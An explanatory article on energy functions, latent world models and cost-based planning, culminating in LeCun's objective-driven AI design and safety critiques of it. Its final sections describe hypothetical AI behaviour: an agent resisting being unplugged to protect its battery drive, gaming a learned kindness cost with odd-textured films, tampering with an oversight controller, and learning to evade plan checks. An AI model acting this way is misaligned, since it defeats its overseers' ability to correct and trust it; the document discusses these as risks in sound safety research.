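# Scalar energy functions as costs and preferences in learned world models

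## Energies, world models and planning by minimisation

An energy function assigns a single number to every configuration of some variables. By convention, a low number means that the configuration's parts fit together or that somebody wants it. The name comes from statistical physics, where lower-energy states are more probable. An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that scores configurations this way and produces its output by finding or sampling those with low energy.

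An agent can plan by combining an energy function with a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The agent tries out action sequences inside the model, adds up the energies of the predicted states, and acts on the sequence with the lowest total. Researchers already control robot arms this way. In their papers, "energy" sometimes means a measure of how plausible a future is and sometimes a measure of how desirable it is. A planner needs both measures, and their formulas can look almost identical.

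### Inference as a search for the lowest energy

LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, set out the form that later work still uses. Let x stand for what the model observes and y for what it has to find. The energy E(x, y) is small when x and y are compatible and large when they clash. Inference means holding x fixed and looking for the y with the smallest energy:

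$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y} E(x, y)$$

If x is a photograph and y is one of six labels (animal, human figure, airplane, truck, car, none of these), the model computes an energy for each label and returns the label with the lowest energy. When y is a sentence, a restored image or a sequence of motor commands, there are far too many candidates to score one by one, so the model needs a search procedure. The search may stop at a local minimum, a y with lower energy than its neighbours but not the lowest energy overall.

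An energy function can also have several equally good minima, which is often what the problem requires. Take the constraint x² + y² = 1, an example from the tutorial, and let the energy be (x² + y² − 1)². At x = 0.6, both y = 0.8 and y = −0.8 have energy 0. An ordinary network trained with squared error to predict y would output their average, y = 0, which has an energy of about 0.41 and violates the constraint. Similarly, when a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, an energy function can assign low energy to both routes, whereas averaging them would give a route that runs into the obstacle.

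### Energies and probabilities

The Gibbs distribution turns energies into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \int e^{-E(x,y')/T}\,dy'$$

The temperature T sets how strongly differences in energy turn into differences in probability. If three candidates have energies 1, 2 and 4, their probabilities at T = 1 are roughly 70%, 26% and 4%. At T = 0.5 the best candidate has a probability of 88%, and at T = 10 the three are nearly equal, at 38%, 34% and 28%. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the minimum, and sampling becomes equivalent to minimising the energy.

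Z, the partition function, is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible y, so for images or long action sequences nobody can compute it. Comparing candidates doesn't require it. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the reason: Z depends on x and is the same for every candidate y. In the ratio of two probabilities it cancels, which leaves

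$$\frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)} = e^{(E(x,y_2) - E(x,y_1))/T}$$

Only the difference in energy matters, and one can add any constant to all the energies without changing anything.

An energy need not come from a probability. For example, E(x, y) = min((y − x)², 1), where y can be any real number, has a clear minimum at y = x, so it can be used to choose y. But e^(−E) never drops below about 0.37 (taking T = 1), so its integral over the whole line is infinite and no Gibbs distribution exists. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) treats the energy as the basic object and doesn't assume that it is derived from a log-probability. LeCun and colleagues had argued earlier that a system which only has to decide, such as one that steers a robot, needs the correct answer to have the lowest energy, but how much higher the others are doesn't matter.

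Energies have no fixed unit. Squaring the energies 1, 2 and 4 gives 1, 4 and 16, which leaves the same option with the lowest energy but changes every Gibbs probability. An energy of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and energies from separate training runs have no common scale.

### Learning an energy, and how it collapses

Training minimises a loss over the parameters of E, once, using the whole dataset, so that the pairs in the data have low energy. Inference is a separate minimisation, of the energy over y, that runs every time the model has to answer.

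The obvious loss is the energy of the observed pairs itself, and for many architectures it fails completely. Suppose that one network f turns x into a vector, another network h turns y into a vector, and the energy is the squared distance between them:

$$E(x, y) = \|f(x) - h(y)\|^2$$

If both networks ignore their inputs and output zeros, every observed pair has energy 0 and the loss is at its minimum. But every absurd pair also has energy 0, so the energy surface is flat and the model cannot rank pairs. This failure is called collapse, and whether it can happen depends on the architecture. Plain regression, with E = ‖y − G(x)‖², cannot collapse, because y enters the energy directly and for a given x only y = G(x) has energy 0. Collapse becomes possible once the model also encodes y.

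Contrastive training is the older remedy. It pushes the energy down on observed pairs and pulls it up on other pairs that the method picks for the purpose. A standard version is the hinge loss

$$L = \max\left(0,\; m + E(x, y) - E(x, \bar{y})\right)$$

where y is the correct answer, ȳ is the wrong answer with the lowest energy, and m is a margin. With m = 1, a correct answer at 0.5 and a wrong one at 0.8 give a loss of 0.7, and training goes on until the gap between them reaches 1. The margin is doing the work. LeCun and colleagues also analyse the perceptron loss, which compares the correct answer with the model's current favourite but asks for no gap, and they find that it can still end in a flat or nearly flat surface.

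Maximum likelihood has the same push and pull. Dai and Du show that the main methods for fitting an energy as a probability model share one gradient,

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\nabla E\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\nabla E\right]$$

where q is the source of the negative samples, the points at which the energy goes up. For exact maximum likelihood q is the model's own distribution, which is expensive to sample. Cheaper methods swap in something else, such as random noise, a second network that learns to produce samples, or a few random steps away from a real data point.

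LeCun has a different objection to contrastive training. A high-dimensional space has very many directions in which the energy could wrongly be low, and in the worst case the number of contrastive samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. He prefers regularised training, which uses no contrastive samples and adds a loss term that limits how much of the space can have low energy.

For models that compare latents, the vectors by which a network represents its inputs, that term keeps the latents informative. LeCun's main example is VICReg. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, write its two parts as

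$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \max\left(0,\; \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j) + \epsilon}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

Here z_j is one of the D components of the latent, the variance is taken over a batch of examples, C is the covariance matrix of the components, and ε is a small constant for numerical stability. The variance term penalises any component whose standard deviation falls below γ, usually 1. The zero-output networks described above have no variance in any component, so they now receive nearly the full penalty. The covariance term stops the network from meeting the variance target by copying one useful number into every component.

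A newer regulariser, SIGReg, projects a batch's latents onto random directions and tests whether each projection looks like a standard Gaussian. Terver and colleagues compared it with VICReg on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A simple classifier trained on the latents reached 91.0% accuracy with SIGReg and 90.1% with VICReg at their best settings, but only 27% and 10% at their worst, where 10% is chance level. Regularisation therefore prevents collapse only if it is tuned, and SIGReg, which has one weight to set instead of VICReg's two, was easier to tune.

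### What training leaves open

Neither remedy determines the energy everywhere. A contrastive loss constrains the energy only at the data and the negative samples, while a regulariser like VICReg constrains the latents of batches drawn from the data. Far from the data and any negative samples, the energy depends on how the network extrapolates.

Dai and Du illustrate this with a two-dimensional example in which the model has a spurious region of low energy far from any data point. Samples from the model's own distribution land in that region, so exact maximum likelihood would raise its energy. Contrastive divergence, a popular method that needs little compute, starts at the data and takes only a few random steps, so it never reaches the region and the false minimum survives training. Score matching, which fits the slope of the energy instead of its value, also uses only the energy near the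 data.

Errors in a learned energy function outside its training data may hardly matter if the model only scores inputs that resemble that data. They matter a good deal when an optimiser minimises the energy, because it seeks the lowest value whether or not training covered that region. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) warns that broad search during planning can amplify model error by selecting candidates exactly where the learned objective extrapolates.

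### World models and joint-embedding prediction

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a world model that predicts the latent of a target, such as the next camera image, instead of its pixels. He argues that nobody can predict the texture of a carpet or the movement of leaves in the wind over any length of time, and that a model that tries will use most of its capacity on details that don't matter. According to *VJEPA* (2026), the proposal was conceptual, and action-conditioned versions that can plan came later.

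Such a model has an encoder f, which maps an observation to a latent, and a predictor g, which takes a latent and an action and outputs the next latent. Its energy is the prediction error:

$$E(x, a, x') = \|g(f(x), a) - f(x')\|^2$$

This compatibility energy measures how well a possible future x′ fits the present x and the action a. Training minimises the energy over recorded transitions and adds a regulariser to prevent collapse, since a constant encoder would make the energy zero everywhere. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), for instance, trains its encoder and predictor together on this energy plus the SIGReg regulariser.

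When a world model predicts in latent space, two futures that the encoder maps to the same latent have the same energy, whatever the present state. This is intended when the futures differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the pattern of the carpet. But the encoder keeps or discards details according to how predictable they are, so a cost computed only from latents can't reflect a discarded difference, even if somebody cares about it.

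The formula above also allows only one predicted latent per action. LeCun's full version gives the predictor an extra, unobserved input and minimises the energy over that too, so a car approaching a fork can have two low-energy futures. The planners discussed here mostly omit this input and predict a single future for each action sequence.

Terver and colleagues tested how much the regularisers matter for planning in Two Rooms, a simulated navigation task with a wall in the way. Their full model reached the goal in 97% of trials. Removing either the variance term or the covariance term lowered success by about 50 percentage points, and removing a term that keeps successive latents close lowered it by about 35. The largest drop, to 1% success, came from removing a component that isn't in VICReg, a small network that predicts the action taken between two successive latents. The researchers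 attribute this drop to spurious correlations. A plausible mechanism is that an encoder can record the position of the wall, which varies between episodes but is fixed within each one. Such latents are diverse and perfectly predictable, but they are useless for steering because they omit the agent's position.

### A plan worked by hand

The planner minimises a planning cost, a number that measures how undesirable a predicted future is. This cost is needed in addition to the compatibility energy, which does not measure desirability.

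Take a cart on a line. It stands at position 0 and its goal is position 3. At each step it may move by −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the world model is simply s′ = s + a. After each of two steps it pays (s − 3)², the squared distance from the goal. The total for a plan (a₁, a₂) is

$$J(a_1, a_2) = (a_1 - 3)^2 + (a_1 + a_2 - 3)^2$$

There are sixteen possible plans, few enough to score them all.

| First move | second −1 | second 0 | second 1 | second 2 |
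| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 41 | 32 | 25 | 20 |
| 0 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| 1 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The best plan is (2, 1), with a total cost of 1. The cart reaches 2, which adds a cost of 1, and then reaches 3, which adds nothing. The plan (2, 2) has a cost of 2 because the cart overshoots to 4. The plan (1, 2) also ends exactly on the goal, but its cost is 4 because the cart is two units away after the first step instead of one. If the cost covered only the final position, (2, 1) and (1, 2) would tie at zero, so the planner ranks (2, 1) above (1, 2) only because the cost covers the whole path.

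### Four scalars that are easy to confuse

The cart is simple enough to separate four quantities that all appear in this literature as "the energy", "the cost" or "the value".

| Scalar | What it scores | For the cart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compatibility energy | a transition: state, action, next state | (s′ − s − a)². After a move of 2 from 0, landing at 2 scores 0 and landing at 3 scores 1 |
| Immediate cost | a single state, now | (s − 3)². It is 9 at position 0, 4 at position 1 and 0 at position 3 |
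| Cost-to-go | a state, by the least total cost of getting from there to the goal | 1 from position 0, and 0 from position 1 |
| Lyapunov function | a state, for a system whose way of acting is settled | (s − 3)² runs 9, 1, 0 under the plan (2, 1), but stays at 9 if the cart never moves |

The compatibility energy and the immediate cost can be lowest at different positions. After a move of 2 from position 0, the compatibility energy is lowest at position 2, where the cart will be, while the immediate cost is lowest at position 3, where the cart should be. A planner that confused the two would either predict that the cart ends up at 3 because 3 is the goal, or treat 2 as the goal because the cart is predicted to end up there.

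Unlike immediate cost, cost-to-go measures future cost. Position 1 has an immediate cost of 4, but its cost-to-go is 0, because one move of 2 puts the cart on the goal and cost is counted only on arrival. A planner that knows the cost-to-go doesn't have to search far into the future, so LeCun's design includes a critic, a trained module that predicts future cost from the present state.

A Lyapunov function is a scalar that decreases along every path a system takes until the system comes to rest, so finding one proves the system stable. The last row of the table shows that the same formula can decrease under one policy and stay constant under another, so a score that is low at the goal doesn't by itself prove stability.

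In a JEPA the two kinds of energy are particularly easy to mix up. To plan, most systems encode a picture of the goal, x_g, roll the predictor forward along the candidate actions and measure how far the last predicted latent is from the goal's latent:

$$J(a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}) = \|\hat{z}_T - f(x_g)\|^2, \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = g(\hat{z}_t, a_t), \quad \hat{z}_0 = f(x_0)$$

*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) analyses this objective. Like the prediction error, it is a squared distance between a predicted latent and an encoded image, but the image is now the goal rather than the one that followed in the data. A large prediction error means that the prediction was wrong, whereas a large value of this objective can come from a perfectly accurate prediction of a state far from the goal. According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), people have written this cost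 by hand after training in every joint-embedding world model deployed so far. The model learns from data what will happen, and a person decides that distance between latents will measure how good a state is.

The details of that choice vary. The robot planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) adds up absolute differences instead of squares. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the baseline cost averages squared differences over 256 image patches with 1,280 channels each. This reduces 327,680 numbers to one and gives every patch equal weight, whether it shows the object or the background. Terver and colleagues sum the distance over all predicted steps, as the cart example does, which beat scoring only the final state by 8%.

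Distance to the goal is also at best a proxy for cost-to-go. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) notes that the raw distance can have many local minima and proposes training the encoder so that distances between latents match the cost of reaching the goal.

### Planning again at every step

Carrying out a whole plan blindly would be risky even with the right cost, because small prediction errors add up. Model-predictive control deals with this by planning a sequence, carrying out only the first action or the first few, observing the result and planning again. LeCun describes the loop for his own architecture:

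1. The encoder turns the current observation into a latent.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost scores the predicted states and adds up the scores.
5. The planner changes the actions to lower the total, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it stops improving.
6. The agent carries out the first action and goes back to step 1.

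The procedure is decades old in control engineering. What is new, as LeCun notes, is that the agent learns the model and the cost.

Suppose the cart's wheels slip and its first move of 2 takes it only to position 1. If it follows the original plan, its next move of 1 leaves it at position 2, short of the goal. If it replans from position 1, a move of 2 has zero cost and takes it to the goal. Replanning can correct errors in the predicted state because the next observation reveals them. It can't correct a cost function that assigns a lower cost to the wrong state, because observations can't show that a preference is wrong.

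Step 5 takes most of the computation. Four possible moves gave sixteen plans of two steps, but they give over a million plans of ten steps. A robot arm's actions are continuous, so its plans cannot all be listed. Most planners use one of two search methods.

The cross-entropy method needs only scores. It draws action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, keeps the best few, resets the distribution to their mean and spread, and draws again. *V-JEPA 2* starts from mean zero and unit variance for every action. For the cart, let the moves be any real numbers from −1 to 2, and suppose the first draw contains (2, 2), (1, 2), (1, 1), (0, 2), (0, 0) and (−1, 1), with costs 2, 4, 5, 10, 18 and 25. Keeping the best three gives a mean of about (1.33, 1.67) and a standard deviation of 0.47 for each move. The next samples cluster around that mean, and those that fall near (2, 1) pull the mean closer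 to it. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) uses this search with the plain goal distance as its cost, which is about the closest thing the field has to a standard recipe.

A similar method, model predictive path integral control, keeps all the samples and averages them using the Gibbs formula, with weights proportional to e^(−J/T). At T = 1, the three earlier plans, with costs 1, 2 and 4, get weights of roughly 70%, 26% and 4%, and their weighted average is about (1.97, 1.30). Terver and colleagues used this method for their Two Rooms result.

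Gradient descent uses more information. If the cost and the world model are differentiable, the planner can compute how the total would change with each action, by passing derivatives back through every prediction step, and then shift all the actions a little downhill. The weights of the model stay fixed and only the actions move. For the cart the two slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a_1} = 2(a_1 - 3) + 2(a_1 + a_2 - 3), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial a_2} = 2(a_1 + a_2 - 3)$$

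The search starts at (0, 0), where the cost is 18 and the slopes are −12 and −6. Each step subtracts 0.1 times the slope, so the first leads to (1.2, 0.6) with a cost of 4.68, and the second to (1.8, 0.84) with a cost of 1.57. The third step would raise the first move to 2.11, so the planner caps it at the limit of 2. The second move then rises gradually to 1, which brings the search to (2, 1). The first move has the steeper slope because it affects both positions, and gradient descent accounts for this without trying any alternatives. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* applies the same idea to a full action sequence, differentiating its energies through a frozen world model.

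The cart's cost is a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, which is the best case for gradient-based methods. LeCun expects these methods to be efficient when the model and the cost are well behaved, and suggests tree search, dynamic programming or other gradient-free methods when the cost jumps as the actions change. Two Rooms shows a more ordinary difficulty, which is that the best route can begin by moving away from the goal. A plan that heads straight for the goal and stops at the wall may be a local minimum, where every small change to the actions raises the total cost, and gradient descent would stay there. The cross-entropy method can escape if one of its samples happens to go around the wall, but this becomes less likely as the number of consecutive actions that must be right increases.

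## The view that one summed cost should drive the agent

A planner minimises whatever cost it receives, so the agent's behaviour depends on where that cost comes from. In the 2022 position paper that introduced the JEPA, LeCun proposes a single cost module to compute it. The module takes the current state of the world, or one predicted by the world model, and outputs one number. LeCun calls this number the energy and describes it as the agent's "discomfort", so it is a planning cost, not a compatibility energy. The agent's overall objective is to stay in states where this energy is low on average.

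### Drives and their weights

The module adds an intrinsic cost, which engineers fix in advance, to a critic, which learns:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), \qquad IC(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\, IC_i(s), \qquad TC(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

TC is short for trainable cost, LeCun's other name for the critic. Each IC_i and TC_j is a sub-cost that gives the agent one drive, and the weights u_i and v_j set how much each drive counts relative to the others.

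LeCun's candidates for a robot's intrinsic cost include excessive force on its body, dangerous heat or chemicals, high power consumption and a nearly empty battery. A legged robot could have a term that rewards standing up. Another term could reward curiosity, because exploring new situations gives the world model more varied training data. He also lists social drives, which could reward human company and praise and penalize human pain. Force and battery level can be measured with a sensor and a line of code, but LeCun doesn't explain how a program would measure somebody's pain. Most of the later dispute concerns terms of that kind.

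A separate module, the configurator, sets the weights for each task. A robot might have one sub-cost for heat and another for low battery. Taking the hot route to its charger scores 3 for heat and 1 for battery, while waiting in the corridor scores 1 and 2. With both weights at 1, the corridor has the lower total, 3 against 4. If the configurator raises the battery weight to 5, the hot route has the lower total, 8 against 11. The robot now prefers the hot route, although neither sub-cost has changed.

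The configurator also adjusts the perception module and the world model, so that the same circuits can serve many tasks, one at a time. LeCun wants the configurator to have less freedom over the intrinsic cost than over the critic. He suggests letting it change only the weights on the intrinsic cost's terms, because more complex control could make the basic drives, including the safety guardrails, hard to manage. The critic can be more flexible. It could be a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that takes the current subgoal as an extra input and measures how far the state is from meeting it, such as whether a nut is on its screw. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals, and he calls it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal.

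### How the critic learns

The intrinsic cost scores a state only by how it feels to the agent at that moment. A robot reaching for a hot stove is not yet in pain, so the intrinsic cost alone gives it no reason to stop unless the planner looks far enough ahead to predict the burn. The critic provides that foresight with less computation.

Its training data come from the agent's own history. As the agent acts and plans, the intrinsic cost module stores triples (τ, s_τ, IC(s_τ)) in a short-term memory, where τ is a time, s_τ is the state at that time and IC(s_τ) is the state's intrinsic energy. To train the critic, the system retrieves a past state together with the intrinsic energy from a later time τ + δ, and adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce

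$$\| IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \|^2$$

Suppose the cart on a line has intrinsic cost (s − 3)². If it starts at 0 and makes moves of 2 and 1, the memory holds (0, 0, 9), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 0). With δ = 1, the critic learns to output 1 at position 0 and 0 at position 2. If the cart moves one unit at a time in another episode, position 0 leads to position 1, where the energy is 4. Trained on both episodes, the critic minimises its squared error at position 0 by outputting 2.5, the average of 1 and 4.

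The critic learns what has usually followed a state, given how the agent has behaved in the past. Its estimate can be well above the cost-to-go, which assumes the best possible behaviour. With the simple loss, the critic also predicts the energy at just one later moment, whereas cost-to-go is the sum of the energies at all later moments. LeCun says that more complex schemes could predict a discounted sum, in which later energies count for less, and he compares the method to the critics used in reinforcement learning. The memory can also hold states that the world model imagined during planning, in which case the critic's targets contain the world model's errors.

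LeCun expects agents of this type to have an equivalent of emotions. He likens pain and hunger to the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation to the critic's predictions.

### Why the intrinsic cost must not learn

The critic has a fixed standard to learn from only because the intrinsic cost stays the same. LeCun insists that neither training nor outside modification may change this cost, because the agent's behaviour could otherwise collapse or drift towards something bad. If the process that lowers the agent's discomfort could also redefine discomfort, the easiest solution would be a cost of zero everywhere, which would give the agent no reason to act. This would resemble the collapse of an energy-based model whose networks output zeros.

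Building the cost into the agent also has a practical advantage. In reinforcement learning, the environment usually supplies the reward, so the agent has no access to the reward function and has to estimate its slope by trying many actions. LeCun's agent has a differentiable cost function built in, so it can plan by gradient descent without carrying out trial actions.

However, the lock applies only to the sub-costs, and the configurator can still adjust their weights. A guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect, even if its formula can't be changed. LeCun's preference for simple weights shows that he sees some risk here, but he sets no minimum weight for a guardrail.

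### Stating an objective instead of programming a behaviour

LeCun distinguishes four ways to specify what an agent does. Engineers can program a behaviour for given conditions, write an objective and let the agent find actions that minimise it, or train a policy to copy an expert directly. The agent can also watch experts and infer the objective their behaviour seems to optimise, which produces a new sub-module for the critic.

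He favours the written objective because, he argues, it is much simpler to engineer than a complete behaviour and holds up better when conditions change. The slipping cart illustrates the second claim, since it fell short of its goal with fixed moves but reached it by replanning.

The argument is convincing for goals like this one, where the objective fits on one line. It is weaker for a goal like "be considerate", where the objective may be as hard to write down as the behaviour. Adaptability is also a risk when the objective is bad, because the agent can find unforeseen ways to satisfy it. A rigid program would at least fail in ways its programmer could trace.

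### Guardrails: terms in the sum or conditions to meet?

In 2022 LeCun mentioned safety guardrails only briefly, as cost terms. Meta AI's summary of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, lists "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" as a form of immediate discomfort, alongside damage to the agent, so breaking a rule also raises the energy.

Guardrails became far more prominent when LeCun began to present the design as "objective-driven AI". *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), the slides for a talk at MIT, separates a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, from a guardrail objective, defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner looks for actions that minimise both. Guardrail costs apply to the whole predicted trajectory, so a dangerous state along the way raises a plan's cost even if the plan ends safely.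 Each level of a hierarchical plan also has its own guardrails. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level reduces the distance to Paris and sets the airport as a subgoal, and a lower level works out how to get a taxi there.

The MIT slides extend the scheme to chatbots. The system would first plan the latent of its answer by gradient descent, using a task cost and guardrail costs for properties such as factuality and toxicity. A language model would then turn the latent into text. LeCun claimed that such a system wouldn't need fine-tuning on human ratings, and that minimising the costs "gives guarantees". But minimisation guarantees at most a low total cost, which is evidence against toxicity only if the toxicity term detects toxic answers. That term would presumably be a trained network, since nobody has a formula for toxicity. If so, "immutable" can only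 mean that engineers freeze the network after training.

Some of LeCun's wording suggests a different kind of guardrail. On one MIT slide, the guardrail modules "implement constraints". In slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) describes a search for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". In optimisation, "subject to" normally introduces a constraint, a limit that must hold no matter what would be gained by breaking it.

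Suppose that the cart must not stop at position 2, where it would block a fire door, and that stopping there adds a guardrail cost w. The plan (2, 1) now costs 1 + w. The cheapest plan that doesn't stop at the door is (1, 2), with a cost of 4, so the planner keeps the door clear only if w is above 3. Setting w to 5 is enough, but if the configurator then doubles the weight on the task, (2, 1) costs 7 and (1, 2) costs 8, so the cart blocks the door. A constraint would rule out (2, 1) whatever the weight on the task.

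On the evidence of the slides, guardrails are terms in the sum. The MIT slides define them as objective terms that the planner minimises along with the task, and the slides for a 2024 lecture in Seattle, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), repeat the definition word for word. At Brown they are still "guardrail objectives", which "implement safety constraints", but that phrase describes their purpose and doesn't change how the planner treats them. A constraint would need a limit that the guardrail cost has to stay under and a rule for the case where every available plan breaks a guardrail, and the MIT slides give neither.

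A large enough weight can make a term behave like a constraint, as any w above 3 does in the original example, but the weight needed depends on how much the agent can gain from the task. LeCun also wants every cost module to be differentiable so that the planner can follow its gradient, which suits a gradual penalty better than one that jumps to infinity at the limit.

Guardrails of any kind act only while the agent is planning. LeCun's design also has a faster mode, in which a policy network maps the state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. The network is trained to copy the results of earlier planning, so it may learn cautious behavior from plans that satisfied the guardrails. But in an unfamiliar situation, no guardrail scores the network's action before the agent carries it out.

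### What LeCun and AMI Labs say in 2026

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company that develops world models. His safety claims have hardly changed since the move. In the Seattle lecture he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and he repeated the phrase in slides at New York University (LeCun, 2025). AMI Labs now promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan "subject to safety guardrails". It names industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among its intended uses but does not explain how the guardrails work. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, LeCun said the technology would be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than large language models.

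The claim about control has a clear basis, because a person can change the goal in a planner's explicit cost without retraining the world model. The claim about safety depends on what the guardrail terms measure and how much weight they carry, and the company's statements give no more detail on either point than the slides do.

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports an interview in which LeCun dismissed the risk of extinction. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same interview he attributed recent incidents involving rogue AI agents to leaks in the sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test such agents, which puts the fault in the containment rather than in the agents' objectives.

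That diagnosis is hard to reconcile with LeCun's plan for getting objectives right. In the MIT slides, he proposes to solve the alignment problem "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed ...". If real sandboxes don't fully contain the systems being tested, some of the errors will happen outside them.

On the same slide, LeCun compares designing objectives for machines to making laws, which people already do for "superhuman entities", presumably companies and governments. The comparison is partly fair, because lawmakers also try to steer agents whose actions they can't foresee. But laws contain words like "reasonable", which courts interpret case by case, and legislatures amend laws that work badly. An intrinsic cost has to assign a number to every state without a court to interpret it, and under LeCun's own rule nobody may modify it in a working agent. Engineers could still correct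 it between versions, which is probably when his trial and error would happen.

### How much of the design exists

Existing planners use only a small part of this architecture. V-JEPA 2-AC (the version of V-JEPA 2 that controls a robot arm), DINO-WM and LeWorldModel all plan by minimizing the distance to a goal latent. In LeCun's terms, this distance is a task objective. These planners add no fixed drives or guardrail terms to it, so a configurator would have no weights to set. A person chooses the goal, which is the configurator's most important job.

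The critic has closer precedents in value functions, which are standard in reinforcement learning, and in the trained distances of *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, which give a JEPA planner something similar. But learning the cost of reaching one goal is different from predicting the discomfort of an agent with a dozen competing drives.

The robot results therefore support LeCun's proposal on prediction and search, but they can't support his claims about safety by design, because these planners lack the components meant to provide it. LeCun warned in 2022 that putting the whole architecture together would probably take many years.

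### Who can write the intrinsic cost?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a capable agent kind or obedient. Part of his argument is that the agent's drives would conflict. A robot that is uncomfortable when its battery runs low has a reason to secure its electricity supply and to stop anyone who might unplug it. If kindness is another term in the same sum, the agent will be "torn" between its own goals and people's, and Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect kindness to outweigh its other drives.

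Byrnes thinks the kindness term is an unsolved problem. Engineers could train a network on many examples that people have labelled by how happy or distressed the humans in them are, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. The network would be immutable, as LeCun requires, but reliable only for scenes like those the labellers saw. Byrnes imagines an AI that discovers that films of happy people lower its energy, starts to make its own, and then finds that certain odd textures lower the energy even further. The critic has a similar weakness, because it must judge plans unlike anything in its memory, and a planner that searches widely will tend to find plans that the critic misjudges.

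A gap in the intrinsic cost can leave a capable agent with the wrong aims, while a gap in the design of the world model mostly makes the agent less capable. The first is therefore more serious, even if LeCun's paper is a sketch that underspecifies every module. Byrnes adds that nobody can be sure the problem is solvable until somebody solves it, and that if it isn't, nobody should pursue the research programme.

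Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, responds to Byrnes by proposing changes to the architecture. He doubts that mixed motives are a defect, since people have them too and a totally subservient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands. To keep the mixture healthy, he proposes an "Altruism Controller" that records how much social and instrumental drives (power, resources, novelty) normally contribute to the agent's plans in each context. Saving power may reasonably dominate when a robot plans how to move its arm, but its plan for a whole day should mostly serve the people around it. If the contribution of instrumental drives to a plan is unusually large, the controller triggers a review at a higher level or has the configurator reset the planner.

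Because LeCun's cost is a sum, such a controller could directly compute the share of a plan's benefit that comes from each term. This addresses the conflict between drives, but it relies on the social terms being right. If tidying the kitchen and then recharging improves the social terms by 6 and the battery term by 2, 75% of the benefit is social. Making films with odd textures might improve faulty social terms by 9 and the other terms by 1. The controller would calculate that 90% of the benefit is social and would not flag the plan.

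For errors of this second kind, Leventov proposes further critic modules that check whether a plan's reasoning meets human standards in ethics, psychology, physics and other disciplines. He acknowledges that people disagree about those standards, that it is unclear whether a network could learn them from examples, and that the project would be enormous. He also grants that the Altruism Controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, but points out that other practical approaches to alignment can't be proven safe either. A commenter replied that he had no idea, "not even vaguely", what code would implement the proposal, even if only one person's standards counted. Leventov responded with a follow-up post about training the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" built from a language model. That would make the proposal more concrete, but the agent's values would then come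 from the language model's behaviour, so the question of who specifies them would apply to the language model instead.

In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov accepts the architecture for the sake of argument and asks how safety work would change. He expects the agent's intentions to be easier to see because it plans explicitly with a model that only predicts. If people can decode the model's latents, a supervisor can check a plan for catastrophic states before the agent acts. The check only has to recognise some outcomes as unacceptable, not define kindness, and it can involve a human. Vendrov concedes that a powerful agent could learn to anticipate the checks and evade them.

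He is less hopeful about predicting safety from the design. Most of the system's intelligence goes into prediction while fairly simple drives steer it, so its safety will depend on how the parts interact. He puts more weight on simulation, adversarial testing and governance, much as with self-driving cars. The outcome would depend largely on how much power the operators give the agent, how far ahead they let it plan and how carefully they check its plans. He expects these precautions to become more expensive as agents become more capable, and cites the engineers' rule of thumb that each extra "nine" of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, say) costs ten times as much.

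Vendrov also observes that people could change the agent's motives only through the configurator. This follows from LeCun's ban on modifying the intrinsic cost. The ban prevents a good intrinsic cost from drifting, but it also prevents people from repairing a bad one while the agent is running. They can only adjust the terms' weights, which doesn't help if none of the terms measures what they care about.

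One commenter on the post disagreed with the emphasis on operators, arguing that what matters most is whether the agent is trying to cause a catastrophe. The commenter thought the problem was hard but not hopeless, because designers choose the drives and the training environment. This is a reasonable correction to Vendrov. Testing and supervision can catch some bad plans, but they work much better on an agent that isn't constantly producing them, and whether it does depends on its cost function.

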